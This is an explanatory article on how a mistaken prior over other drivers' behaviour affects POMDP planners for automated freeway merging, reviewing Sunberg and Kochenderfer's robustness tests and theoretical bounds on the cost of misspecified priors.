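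The 2017 paper's explanation is that drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, so the car learns that parameter quickly but sees little evidence of the ones that determine how a driver will react to a merge. If all the parameters are tied together, the car can infer the rest from the desired speed.

Sunberg and colleagues measured performance differently in that paper, using the average time the car took to reach the left lane and the average number of hard-braking events per run. With independent parameters and an average of 0.5 hard-braking events allowed, the omniscient planner reached the lane 9.0 seconds (50%) sooner than a planner that assumed normal drivers. When both had to arrive in 10 seconds on average, the omniscient planner caused 0.40 (50%) fewer hard-braking events per run. A POMDP planner performed about halfway between the two. These results come from 500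 runs per setting, a tenth of the number used later, and show the benefit of knowing the drivers' parameters, not the harm from a wrong prior.

Raising λ should make a planner safer but lower its success rate. In the 2020 results, however, one increase in λ worsened both the unsafe rate and the success rate for the mean-state planner with independent parameters, and the same happened for the all-normal planner with partly correlated ones. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that a more cautious car takes longer to reach the left lane, which gives it more time to run into events that its inaccurate model does not predict. In both cases the number of hard-braking events per kilometre still fell as λ rose, which supports their explanation.

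A prior that makes a car hesitate can reduce hard braking per kilometre but increase the share of runs that are unsafe, because the car travels farther before reaching its lane. Suppose a bold car reaches its lane after 400 metres and causes an average of 0.3 hard-braking events per kilometre, while a cautious one needs the full kilometre and causes 0.2. If the events are independent, about 11% of the bold car's runs are unsafe, compared with about 18% of the cautious car's.

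Sunberg and Kochenderfer also used a wrong prior in the comparison, though they do not present it as one in the main results. They ran the mean-state planner with the filter that assumes full correlation on all three populations, including the one with independent parameters, because this worked better. A planner that reduces its belief to one average driver may benefit less from a correct eight-dimensional belief than from a simpler, wrong one. The best prior for an approximate planner is therefore not always the true distribution.

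### When the planner assumes the wrong correlation

The first robustness test includes only QMDP and POMCPOW. The planners assume that the parameters are either independent or fully correlated, while the true correlation varies between those extremes. Each parameter keeps the same uniform distribution over the same range. For example, drivers with short time gaps remain equally common, but they may or may not also be the fast ones.

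The copula that sets the correlation draws eight correlated numbers from a normal distribution, converts each to its percentile and uses it to pick a value in the corresponding parameter's range. A driver in the 90th percentile for desired speed will probably be high on the other scales when the correlation is strong, but could be anywhere on them when the correlation is zero.

Assuming correlation helped when the parameters were fully correlated, but performance did not drop abruptly when the assumed correlation was wrong. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that neither planner suffers significantly from this kind of error. They describe the differences in words rather than percentages, and they discuss only overall performance, not whether the successes or the unsafe events changed.

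The mild result is surprising because, when the true parameters are independent, a fully correlated prior gives zero probability to almost every driver. It allows only drivers who lie on a single line from fully timid to fully aggressive. However, the filter can still select the level of aggressiveness that best matches a driver's observed movements. This estimate may have the wrong politeness or minimum distance and still predict the driver's movements well over the next few seconds. Excluding the true parameters therefore does most harm when none of the allowed values predicts the driver's behaviour well.

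The 2017 results support the same conclusion. The filter assumed full correlation even in the partly correlated population, where the correlation was 0.75. Planners that used the filter still recovered most of the performance lost by not knowing the drivers' parameters.

### When the true range is narrower or wider than assumed

The second robustness test changes the range from which the simulation draws its drivers' parameters. The normal values stay in the middle, and an expansion factor between 0.2 and 2.0 multiplies the distance from them to each end of the range. The planners always assume the original ranges.

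| | Factor 0.2 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True desired time gap (s) | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| True desired speed (m/s) | about 32 to 34 | 27.8 to 38.9 | about 22 to 44 |
| True maximum acceleration (m/s²) | about 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Planner's assumed time gap (s) | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

Where a wider range would include physically meaningless values, such as a negative minimum distance, the simulation cuts them off.

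With a factor below one, the assumed prior is wide, and every planner succeeded significantly more often than at factor one. When the factor was well above one, making the prior too narrow, performance fell significantly, both in absolute terms and relative to the omniscient planner. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the degradation one-sided and recommend conservative priors, meaning priors with a larger domain than the true one. They say in their discussion that a wide prior reduces performance only slightly, but in their conclusion they say it causes no degradation.

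If we treat the eight parameters as independent and ignore the cut-off values, a factor of two leaves half of the drivers inside the planner's range on any one parameter, but only 0.5⁸ of them, or one in 256, inside it on all eight. Even at a factor of 1.25, 83% of drivers lie outside the range on at least one parameter. The planner's belief then cannot include the exact parameters of most drivers, although a driver within its range may still behave similarly. A factor of 0.2 makes the range five times too wide for every parameter, but every real driver remains inside it.

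### Whether the test shows that priors should be wide

The range test holds the prior fixed and changes the drivers, whereas a designer chooses the prior and has to take the drivers as they are. Changing the drivers also changes how hard the task is. At factor 0.2, all drivers are nearly the same and traffic is easy to predict. At factor 2, a car with a preferred speed of 22 metres per second may share the road with one whose preferred speed is 44. Those two cars can force each other to brake hard even if the automated car makes no mistake, and the run still counts as unsafe.

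A higher success rate at factor 0.2 is therefore no evidence that a wide prior is harmless. The drop at factor 2 need not come from the narrow prior either. The omniscient planner faces the same traffic, which makes the distance from its performance a fairer measure. That distance has two parts:

gap to omniscient = cost of not knowing the drivers + cost of the wrong prior

The first part of the gap is the loss that would remain even with the correct prior, because the planner would still have to infer what each driver is like. The second is the further loss from using the wrong prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at factor 2 the omniscient planner succeeds in 80% of runs and the ordinary planner in 60%. The wrong prior accounts for only 2 points of that 20-point gap if a planner with the correct wide prior would succeed in 62% of runs, but for 18 points if it would succeed in 78%.

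More varied drivers are harder to identify, so the first part probably grows with the expansion factor too. A wider gap at high factors is therefore consistent with the claim that narrow priors cause damage, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage they cause.

The same equation better supports the other half of the claim. If the correct prior would do at least as well as the wrong one, a small gap means that both of its parts are small. A small gap at low factors therefore limits how much a wide prior can hurt performance, but only in the easy traffic where Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured it. When every driver wants a time gap between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, a planner that also allows for 1.0 and 2.0 has few chances to lose anything by hesitating. Nobody measured what happens when drivers vary as much as they do at factor one and the planner assumes twice that range.

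Two other comparisons do hold the drivers fixed while the assumptions change. In ordinary traffic (factor one), the all-normal planner, whose prior has zero width, causes many more unsafe events than planners that start from the true distribution. This is good, direct evidence that very narrow priors make planning less safe. It is weaker evidence about priors that are only somewhat too narrow, since a planner with such a prior could still learn about most drivers.

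In the correlation test, a wide prior did worse than the correct one. When the true parameters are fully correlated, every driver lies on the line from timid to aggressive. A prior that treats the parameters as independent includes that line but spreads its probability over a vastly larger set of drivers who do not exist, which makes it wide by the study's own definition. Part of the difference may be numerical, because 5,000 particles cover eight dimensions much more thinly than 2,000 cover one. Still, the result conflicts with a general rule that extra width does no harm. An overly wide joint prior can hide a useful regularity, in this case that a driver's other parameters can be inferred from their speed.

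For these tests, Sunberg and Kochenderfer show 68% confidence regions based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value. If each point again comes from 5,000 runs, the region for a share of runs extends about 1.4 percentage points in each direction. A one-point difference would be hard to see, but it could matter a great deal for the unsafe rate, since a rise from 2% to 3% means 50% more unsafe runs.

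The range test also keeps the true distribution centred on the planner's prior. Designers may get the centre wrong, and widening the prior does not always fix this. If a designer believes that time gaps run from 1.6 to 2.0 seconds and doubles the range for safety, the new prior runs from 1.4 to 2.2. If the true gaps run from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, it still excludes 40% of drivers. A prior needs to be wide in the direction of the error, and the designer usually does not know that direction.

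Sunberg and Kochenderfer also did not test a pessimistic prior. They widened the range equally on both sides of the normal driver, so it includes more timid drivers as well as more aggressive ones. Their word "conservatively" refers to the size of the range, not to extra weight on dangerous drivers. The result supports keeping every plausible driver in the prior, and there is a mathematical reason to expect a one-sided penalty when a prior leaves some out. The experiment does not show how much probability to give the unlikely drivers.

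### The drivers behind the numbers

In both robustness tests, the planner uses the correct formulas for the drivers' behavior, and only the distribution of their parameters is wrong. Real drivers follow neither IDM nor MOBIL. Researchers developed both models to simulate large-scale traffic flow, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer warn that simulations based on them may not be accurate for individual drivers. For example, neither model makes a driver slow down in advance for someone waiting to merge. A simulated driver responds to the automated car's position and cannot signal it to go ahead.

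The study's "true distribution" is an assumption. The timid and aggressive values come from the traffic literature, but no survey of drivers established that people are spread evenly between them. The 2017 paper concluded that researchers need a detailed understanding of how driver behaviour is distributed and, above all, how its features are correlated.

Nine years later, some of these parameters are still difficult to measure. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard MOBIL values from the literature because highD, a dataset of highway traffic recordings, has too few lane changes to estimate them reliably. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) gives each simulated driver one of three literature-based profiles, conservative, normal or aggressive, and varies the desired speed separately. Each profile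 sets the main parameters of both models, so those parameters are strongly correlated across the simulated drivers. If they are less correlated in real drivers, a planner will learn less from watching real drivers than from watching simulated ones.

Neither robustness test appears to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026. Related work appeared both before and after the 2020 preprint. *Tactical Decision-Making for Highway Driving* (2018), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compares three tree-search methods in a POMDP with the same two driver models and eight hidden parameters per vehicle. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies the QMDP approximation to real-time driving. Its planner chooses among nine manoeuvres over an eight-second horizon, and its belief covers the possible future paths that a learned predictor generates for other road users. It has no fixed prior over temperaments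 that a researcher could widen or narrow in the same way.

The missing comparison could start from the original code, a package called Multilane.jl, which was last updated on 29 May 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The package may take some effort to use. In *General questions regarding the definition of POMDP*, Moritz (2020) asked users of the underlying planning software for advice on a driving problem. Sunberg mentioned his own work on a similar problem and warned that its code was "definitely not release quality". The most useful new run would keep the drivers at factor one, give the planner priors of several widths and centres, and report the success rate and the unsafe rate separately.

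## How much a wrong prior can cost, and why the direction matters

Nobody has run that comparison, but several theorems bound how much a planner can lose when its prior is a given distance from the true distribution. The usual distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. If drivers' time gaps are uniform between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds and the prior is uniform between 1.3 and 1.7, TV is 0.6, because 60% of drivers have gaps that the prior rules out.

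### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues, in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study an agent that chooses one of several actions at each of H steps. Each action has a fixed average reward that the agent does not know. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means that at each step it draws one possible set of average rewards from its belief and takes the action with the highest average in that set. It therefore mostly takes actions that are probably good, but occasionally tries less promising ones.

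In a very long run, the agent will eventually learn to act well if its prior gives the truth even a tiny positive probability, which researchers call a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues are interested in short runs, such as a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. They compare Thompson sampling under the wrong prior with the same method under the right one:

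difference in expected total reward ≤ 2 · H² · B · TV

B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. The bound holds for any number of actions and for priors of any shape. It does not compare the agent with the best possible one, so Thompson sampling could perform poorly under both priors and still satisfy it.

With H = 10 and B = 1, the choice of actions can change the expected total reward by at most 10. At a TV of 0.01, the bound limits the loss to 2. At 0.05 the limit reaches 10, so the bound gives no information for larger errors. For other horizons the cutoff is 1/(2H), which is 0.0125 for 40 decisions.

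The proof follows two agents, one with each prior, through the same environment:

1. While the agents have the same history, their runs can diverge only if they choose different actions. The TV between their complete runs is therefore at most the sum, over all H steps, of the average TV between their choices.
2. Each choice depends on a single draw from the agent's belief. The choices can't be further apart than the beliefs.
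3. After the same history, the two beliefs are on average at most twice as far apart as the two priors were. Some histories drive them much further apart, but the agent with the right prior meets such histories too rarely to raise the average above this limit.
4. The TV between complete runs is therefore at most 2H · TV. A run that diverges can lose at most H · B, and multiplying the two gives the bound.

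The horizon H is squared because the agents can diverge at any of H steps and can then lose reward on up to H steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that no general bound can be much smaller. In their example, one of many ordinary actions gives a reward of almost 1 and the rest give almost nothing. With a small probability ε, a special action gives 1 and is the best choice. Otherwise it gives almost nothing, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. An agent with the right prior tries the special action with probability ε at each step, in case it is the best, and can then identify the best action. An agent whose prior leaves out this small possibility never tries the special action and keeps guessing among the ordinary ones. The TV between the two priors is only ε, but for long runs and small ε the second agent loses about ε · H²/2 in reward, a quarter of the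 upper bound. Simchowitz and colleagues call this prior "rather contrived", and typical losses may be far smaller.

### From Thompson sampling to tree search

The second step of the proof also works for other methods, provided that their choices don't change much faster than their beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues call a method *n-Monte Carlo* if, after any history,

TV between choices ≤ n · TV between beliefs

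The bound then becomes 2 · n · H² · B · TV. Any method whose choice depends only on *n* draws from its belief satisfies the condition, and Thompson sampling does so with n = 1. A method that looks one step further ahead needs many more draws. With 6 actions, 10 draws per action and 10 more per imagined result, Simchowitz and colleagues' formula gives n = 1,380.

The proof doesn't rely on the problem's simple structure either, so Simchowitz and colleagues extend the result to POMDPs. In this setting, each run has an environment that is drawn from the true distribution and stays fixed, while a hidden state changes from step to step. The freeway problem has this form if the environment consists of the temperaments of all the drivers the car will meet.

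Step 4 also applies to safety, because an unsafe run is an event. If a planner is *n*-Monte Carlo, a wrong prior can change its unsafe rate or its success rate by at most 2 · n · H · TV. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planners draw 1,000 samples per decision and make about 40 decisions in a kilometre, so if we treat the particle filter's output as the exact belief, the limit is 80,000 · TV. Since a rate can't change by more than 1, this limit is informative only when TV is below 0.0000125, and an error that small would hardly matter in practice.

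Running more simulations improves the planner but weakens the guarantee. A planner with unlimited simulations would always take the exact best action, and there may then be no finite *n*. In the merging example, the car should merge when its belief that the driver is cooperative is above 0.8. Suppose the driver does not slow. A car that started from an assumed cooperative share of 0.969 now has a belief of 0.796 and gives up, while one that started from 0.970 has a belief of 0.802 and merges. The beliefs differ by 0.006, but the choices differ by 1. Starting shares that put the two beliefs even closer to 0.8, on either side, would make the ratio of the difference in choices to the difference in beliefs arbitrarily large.

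### Planners that take the exact best action

A sudden change of action need not be expensive, because at the threshold both actions are equally good. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, obtain a bound for exact planners that does not require smooth choices. They assume that the planner's transition and observation models are correct and that it follows the policy that would be optimal if its prior were right. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and C, and γ is the discount factor, then

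extra cost compared with the true optimum ≤ 4 · C · TV / (1 − γ)

Kara and Yüksel define total variation as twice the quantity used here, so their own formula has a 2 in place of the 4.

The proof keeps the policy fixed and replaces the assumed distribution with the true one. This changes the probability of any event by at most TV, which limits the change in the policy's expected cost. The best achievable cost under the two distributions can differ by no more than the same amount. Adding these two limits gives the bound. Because costs cannot be negative, the same steps give a bound half as large, with a 2 in place of the 4 in the formula.

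This guarantee is stronger than the one for Thompson sampling. At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of about 10 steps, Kara and Yüksel's formula remains informative up to a TV of 0.25, and the halved version up to 0.5. Neither limit shrinks as the horizon grows. The bound also applies to parameters that never change, because it does not rely on the planner forgetting its prior.

The halved bound can still be far above the actual loss. In the merging example, a reward between −4 and 1 corresponds to a cost between 0 and 5, and the car makes only one decision, so the halved bound is 10 · TV. If the true cooperative share is 0.6 and the planner assumes 0.98, the bound is 3.8 and the actual loss is 1.22. If the planner assumes 0.95, the bound is 3.5, but the car behaves correctly and loses nothing.

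No practical planner for a problem as large as the freeway task takes the exact best action, so each of these theorems applies to an idealised version of the planners in the experiment.

### When almost the right values are not enough

The bound guarantees that an exact planner's loss goes to zero as TV does. But TV can be large even when two distributions look nearly the same. If every driver wants a gap of 1.500 seconds and the planner assumes 1.501, the distributions have no value in common, so TV is 1, although most people would call this prior excellent.

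*Weak convergence* is a less strict standard. A sequence of priors converges weakly to the true distribution if the average of every bounded, continuous function under those priors approaches its average under the true distribution. By this standard, moving all the probability by a thousandth of a second is a small change. Kara and Yüksel show that weak convergence does not guarantee good decisions.

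One of their examples has a coarse sensor. A hidden number is either 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the sensor reports only whether it is at least 0.5. The agent must guess the number, and its loss is the square of its error. Since both values produce the same report, the best guess is 0.75, with an average loss of 1/16. If the planner instead assumes that the lower value is 0.499, it expects the sensor to separate the two values and takes "at least 0.5" as proof that the number is 1. It then guesses 1 every time, with an average loss of 1/8. Assuming 0.4999 would give the same loss. The tiny error does lasting damage because it changes how the planner interprets an observation.

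In another example, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, but the assumed prior divides that range into narrow stripes and gives every second stripe zero probability. The sensor reports the true value half the time and a random number otherwise. When a report falls in an excluded stripe, the planner discards it as noise. As the stripes become finer, the prior converges weakly to the true distribution, but the total variation distance between them stays at 0.5 and the planner's cost stays about 19% above the optimum.

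Weak convergence is enough under some conditions. The set of actions must be closed and bounded, and the cost must be bounded and change continuously with the state and the action. The distribution of observations must also change smoothly with the state, as it does when a sensor adds normally distributed noise to its reading. In problems with several steps, the next state's distribution must vary continuously too.

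The freeway task violates two of these conditions. The car observes positions and speeds exactly, although random disturbances to each driver's acceleration similarly blur the link between temperament and movement. The penalty for hard braking is also discontinuous. Braking at 3.99 metres per second squared incurs no penalty, while braking at 4.01 counts as unsafe, so a very small error in a driver's parameters can mean that a run predicted to be safe turns out to be unsafe.

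The distinction matters to anyone who estimates a prior from data. If an engineer records 10,000 drivers and uses the list of measured time gaps as the prior, the list converges weakly to the true distribution as it grows. But its TV distance from a continuous distribution is always 1, because a finite list has probability zero under that distribution, so the TV bounds give no information however many drivers the engineer records. If the true distribution has a density, the engineer can instead fit a smooth density to the data, which can converge in TV.

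Convergence may still be slow. With the methods Simchowitz and colleagues give for learning a prior from many separate runs, the number of runs needed to reach a given TV grows with 1/TV². Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 with H = 10 and B = 1 requires a TV of 0.0025 or less, and halving that TV takes four times as many runs. Their method for rewards that are either 0 or 1 also needs at least two observations of the same action in a run. One observation per run is enough to estimate an action's average reward across runs, but not to separate real variation between runs from chance. Engineers who want to know how much drivers differ have the same problem if they see each driver react only once.

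Simchowitz and colleagues also ran a simulation with six actions and ten steps per run. The actions formed two groups of three, and average rewards were highly correlated within each group. An agent that learned only the mean of the prior and assumed no correlation levelled off at a much lower reward than one that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory runs, the agent that learned the correlations did nearly as well as one with the correct prior. Wrong correlations did more harm here than the freeway experiment would suggest.

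### When the model is wrong as well

The bounds so far assume that only the prior is wrong. Demirci and colleagues also allow errors in the transition and observation models. A revised version of their paper distinguishes two situations.

In *policy transfer*, the controller updates its belief with the true model but follows a policy computed for an approximate model. An engineer might do this when the true model is too complicated to plan with. In the *misspecified model* case, the controller also updates its belief with the approximate model. This is the usual case in practice, because an engineer who has only an approximate model must use it for both tasks.

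For the misspecified case, the main bound is

extra cost ≤ A · Δ + [2 · L · D · (3 − 2δ₂) / (1 − γK)] · TV

A = 2L · [γ / (1 − γ)² + 1 / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))]

The first term accounts for the error from the wrong model, and the second for the error from the wrong prior. Δ is 3D times the sum of the largest TV error in the transition probabilities and the largest in the observation probabilities, where D is the greatest distance between any two states. L limits how quickly the optimal cost can change as the belief changes. The constants K and δ₂ come from the earlier belief-error formula. K measures how much of an old error remains after an update, and δ₂ measures how much observations overlap. For policy transfer, the second part of A disappears and 2 − δ₂ replaces 3 − 2δ₂.

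With γ = 0.9 and both K and δ₂ at 0.5, A is 180 · L for policy transfer and about 216 · L for a controller that also uses the wrong model for its beliefs. Bad belief updates therefore add only about 20% to the model term. Model errors affect the bound much more than prior errors do. In the misspecified case, a TV error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities adds as much to the bound as a TV error of 0.89 in the prior. If costs count equally over an unlimited future and K is below 1, the prior drops out of the bound.

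This comparison doesn't apply to a driver's temperament. The theorem requires γK to be below 1. It also requires either that nearby states have nearly the same distribution of next states, or that every step bring different states closer together on average. A fixed, continuous parameter meets neither of these last two conditions, since time gaps of 1.50 and 1.51 seconds stay 0.01 seconds apart forever. If temperament has only a few possible values, nearby states are no longer a problem, but K is then 3 − 2δ₂. With γ at 0.9, the bound holds only if δ₂ is above 0.94, which means that observations look almost the same whatever the state. For parameters that stay fixed, Kara and Yüksel's simpler bound is the useful one.

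### The same distance in both directions

TV is symmetric, so swapping the true distribution and the assumed prior leaves it unchanged. Suppose time gaps really range from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds and the prior covers 0.5 to 2.5. TV is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if the two ranges are swapped. A bound that depends on the priors only through TV allows the same loss in both cases, so it cannot explain why the freeway planners' performance fell when drivers varied more than the prior allowed, but not when they varied less.

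In the example with the special action, the direction of the error determines whether the agent loses or gains. If its prior leaves out the small possibility that the special action is best, the agent loses about ε · H²/2. In the reverse case, the special action is never best, but the agent's prior gives that possibility a probability of ε. The agent then sometimes tries the action by mistake, learns from the resulting reward which ordinary action is good, and gains about ε · H²/2 compared with an agent that has the correct prior. The TV between the correct and wrong priors is ε in both cases. The gain depends on a weakness of Thompson sampling, which never takes an action just to learn from it. An exact planner would try the special action immediately under either prior.

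### A bound that depends on direction

To get a bound that distinguishes the two directions, compare the two densities at each parameter value. Let f(θ) be the true density and p(θ) the assumed prior, and suppose that the true density is never more than M times the assumed one:

f(θ) ≤ M · p(θ) for every θ

Now take any fixed policy. A planner that updates its belief also counts as one, because its prior and its observations together determine what it does. Let u(θ) be the probability that a run under this policy is unsafe when the hidden parameters are θ. The unsafe rate that the planner's own assumptions predict is the average of u over the assumed prior, and the true rate is the average over the true distribution:

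predicted rate = ∫ u(θ) p(θ) dθ

true rate = ∫ u(θ) f(θ) dθ ≤ ∫ u(θ) · M · p(θ) dθ = M · predicted rate

The inequality holds because u(θ) is a probability and cannot be negative. The argument also requires u(θ) to be the same in both lines, so the planner's model of how each kind of driver behaves must be correct.

In the merging example, the car that assumes 98% of drivers are cooperative gives aggressive drivers a probability of 0.02. Their true share is 0.4, so M is 0.4/0.02 = 20. The car always merges and predicts an unsafe rate of 2%, so the bound is 20 × 2% = 40%, which equals the true rate.

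For two uniform distributions, if the assumed range contains the true one, M is the width of the assumed range divided by the width of the true one. The prior from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds has M = 2 when the true range is 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. If the two ranges are swapped, no finite M exists, because the assumed density is zero for some real drivers and no multiple of zero can match their true density.

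Without a finite M, the best one can do is add the share of drivers that the prior leaves out:

true rate ≤ m · predicted rate + share left out

Here *m* is the largest density ratio among the values the prior includes. If the planner assumes 1.3 to 1.7 seconds and the true range is 1.0 to 2.0, *m* is 0.4 and the share left out is 0.6. The true unsafe rate could then be as high as 62% even if the planner predicts 5%. The planner may do much better with drivers outside its range, but we can't infer that from its prediction.

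For a fixed policy, the true unsafe rate is at most the predicted rate plus TV. This limit is of little use when unsafe runs are rare. If the predicted rate is 0.1% and TV is 0.5, the true rate could be as high as 50.1%. With the same predicted rate and an M of 2, it can be at most 0.2%.

### One driver with eight parameters

M depends heavily on how the parameters are related. For example, a driver in the freeway simulation has eight parameters, all uniform, and the designer might double every range for safety. If the parameters are fully correlated in both the prior and reality, a single number determines all eight, so doubling its range halves the density and M is 2. If all eight are independent, the density halves eight times and M is 2⁸ = 256.

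| Assumed range | Parameters | TV | M | Drivers outside the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true range | Fully correlated | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| Twice the true range | Independent | 0.996 | 256 | 0% |
| Half the true range | Fully correlated | 0.5 | None | 50% |
| Half the true range | Independent | 0.996 | None | About 99.6% |

The last row ignores the simulation's cut-offs, which make the actual share outside somewhat smaller.

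To guarantee a true unsafe rate of at most 10%, the planner's predicted rate must be at most 5% if M is 2, and at most about 0.04% if M is 256. Few planners could meet the 0.04% limit, and few simulations would be long enough to confirm that a planner had met it.

The factor M grows when the outcome depends on several drivers. With ten drivers whose temperaments are independent of each other, the individual factors multiply, so M becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 even in the correlated case.

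M can be infinite even if the prior covers a wide range. If real drivers' parameters are fully correlated but the planner assumes they are independent, all real drivers lie on a single line to which the prior assigns zero probability. M is then infinite, which removes the guarantee but does not prove that any harm will follow. The planners in the freeway experiment performed reasonably well despite this error.

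### How loose the bound is

The true rate reaches M times the predicted rate only in the worst case, when every unsafe run involves parameter values whose density the prior understates by the full factor. For a wide uniform prior one can calculate the rate exactly. With M = 2, half of the drivers in the planner's predictions are real types and the other half are imaginary ones from outside the true range, so

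true rate = 2 · predicted rate − rate with imaginary drivers

Suppose the predicted unsafe rate is 5%. If the imaginary drivers would cause unsafe runs 8% of the time, the true rate is 2%, well below the prediction. If they would cause them only 1% of the time, the true rate is 9%, close to the limit of 10%. A wide prior therefore overstates the danger when the imaginary drivers are more dangerous than the real ones, and understates it when they are safer. On the freeway, the imaginary drivers could be more or less dangerous than the real ones, because the risk of merging in front of an aggressive driver depends on that driver's speed.

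A designer can use the bound without knowing the true distribution, as long as they are confident that no kind of driver is more than M times as common as the prior assumes. They can then simulate many complete runs with drivers drawn from the assumed prior, count the unsafe runs and multiply by M. The result depends on the driver model being right, and a weighted reward like the one in the freeway study does not cap it at any fixed level.

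The bound also does not limit how far the success rate can fall. The same inequality limits the true rate of failed runs to M times the predicted rate, but this limit is loose when a cautious planner already predicts many failures. In the merging example, a car that assumes 40% of drivers are cooperative never merges. Its predicted and true unsafe rates are both zero, so the bound holds, but its success rate is also zero. With the correct prior, it would merge successfully in 54% of runs.

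## Whether observation corrects the prior in time

The bounds so far compare two distributions before a run begins. The planner keeps observing during the run, and many people argue that the prior is therefore unimportant because evidence eventually outweighs it. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the philosophical version of this argument. When critics complain that Bayesian probabilities are subjective, Bayesians reply that people with sufficiently similar priors will agree in the long run if they see the same evidence.

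Observation corrects a planner's prior in time only if the prior gives some weight to the true parameter values, the evidence arrives before the first irreversible action, and the planner's model interprets informative observations correctly.

### A grain of truth

If the prior gives the true parameter value a probability of 0.02, then any sequence of observations is at most 50 times as likely under the true model as under the planner's prior. Each step at which the planner predicts worse than the true model raises this ratio on average. Because the ratio cannot exceed 50, the planner cannot keep predicting badly forever.

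Blackwell and Dubins (1962) proved a more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let P be the distribution that the planner's prior implies. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q (absolute continuity), then, with probability one under Q, the total variation distance between the two distributions' forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

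The online QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the observed history. This ratio almost surely settles at a positive, finite value. Once it has settled, new observations no longer favour either distribution, so the two must give nearly the same forecasts.

The condition is asymmetric, so a prior that is too wide satisfies it, while one that leaves out some real drivers may not. It is also weaker than requiring a finite M, because it allows the true density to exceed the assumed one by an unlimited factor as long as the prior rules out nothing that can happen. If P and Q have no possible sequences in common, the distance can stay at 1 forever.

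The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 40 flips, about the number of decisions the car makes in a kilometre of freeway driving, their predictions for the next flip still differ by 0.14. After 600 flips, that difference is about 0.01, but the distance between their forecasts of all future flips is still 0.23, down from 0.99.

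Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not cover this coin, because both observers have continuous priors, which give the exact value 0.65 a probability of zero. The observers still converge, by a different theorem, because both priors have positive density around 0.65. For a continuous parameter such as a time gap, a "grain of truth" therefore means some probability near the true value.

### Where beliefs settle when the prior excludes the truth

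Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens without a grain of truth. Under general conditions, the belief concentrates on the included values that come closest to the true distribution of observations. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(θ) = Σₒ f(o) · log [f(o) / Z(o | θ)]

Here f(o) is the true probability of observation *o*, and Z(o | θ) is its probability if the parameter is θ.

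In the merging example, the planner models only cooperative drivers, who slow with probability 0.9, and aggressive drivers, who slow with probability 0.2. If a driver actually slows 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.31 for "cooperative" and 0.38 for "aggressive", so with enough observations the planner becomes certain that the driver is cooperative. The result switches at 58%, so the planner would become just as certain that a driver who slows 55% of the time is aggressive.

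When the prior excludes the true value, the belief still narrows just as it would around a correct one, so the result looks like successful learning to the planner. The harm depends on how well the nearest included value predicts the behaviour that matters. If the prior covers time gaps from 1.3 to 1.7 seconds and a driver keeps a gap of 1.1, the belief will gather near 1.3. At 30 metres per second, the planner then expects this driver to want 6 metres more space than they do. That error may be tolerable. It would be worse if a driver slowed 60% of the time while the car was signalling but never after it started to move over.

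### Priors that prevent the correcting action

Even if a prior gives the true environment positive probability, observation is not guaranteed to correct it when the evidence depends on the agent's own actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's prior gives positive probability to every computable environment.

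Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. They choose any computable policy π and add an environment ν that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays zero reward for ever. The new prior mixes ν with the ordinary mixture of environments ξ in these proportions:

½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

With ε = 0.1, ν starts out ten times as probable as ξ. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio at ten to one however long the run lasts. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1 if ξ is true. The expected value of departing is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.09. As long as the agent expects more than 0.1 from following π, it never departs and never discovers that the punishment does not exist.

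This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the agent does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that it generally does not learn the value of the actions it avoids.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any loop that yields some reward, even in smaller problems such as POMDPs. Nobody would deliberately choose such an artificial prior, but a designer can easily create a milder version accidentally by assigning too high a probability that an untried action ends in disaster.

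The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do so. With the numbers above, an agent using it would act on ξ about one time in eleven, and might then try something new. On a road, however, exploring can mean merging in front of a driver the planner believes is dangerous, which can cause a crash if the belief is right.

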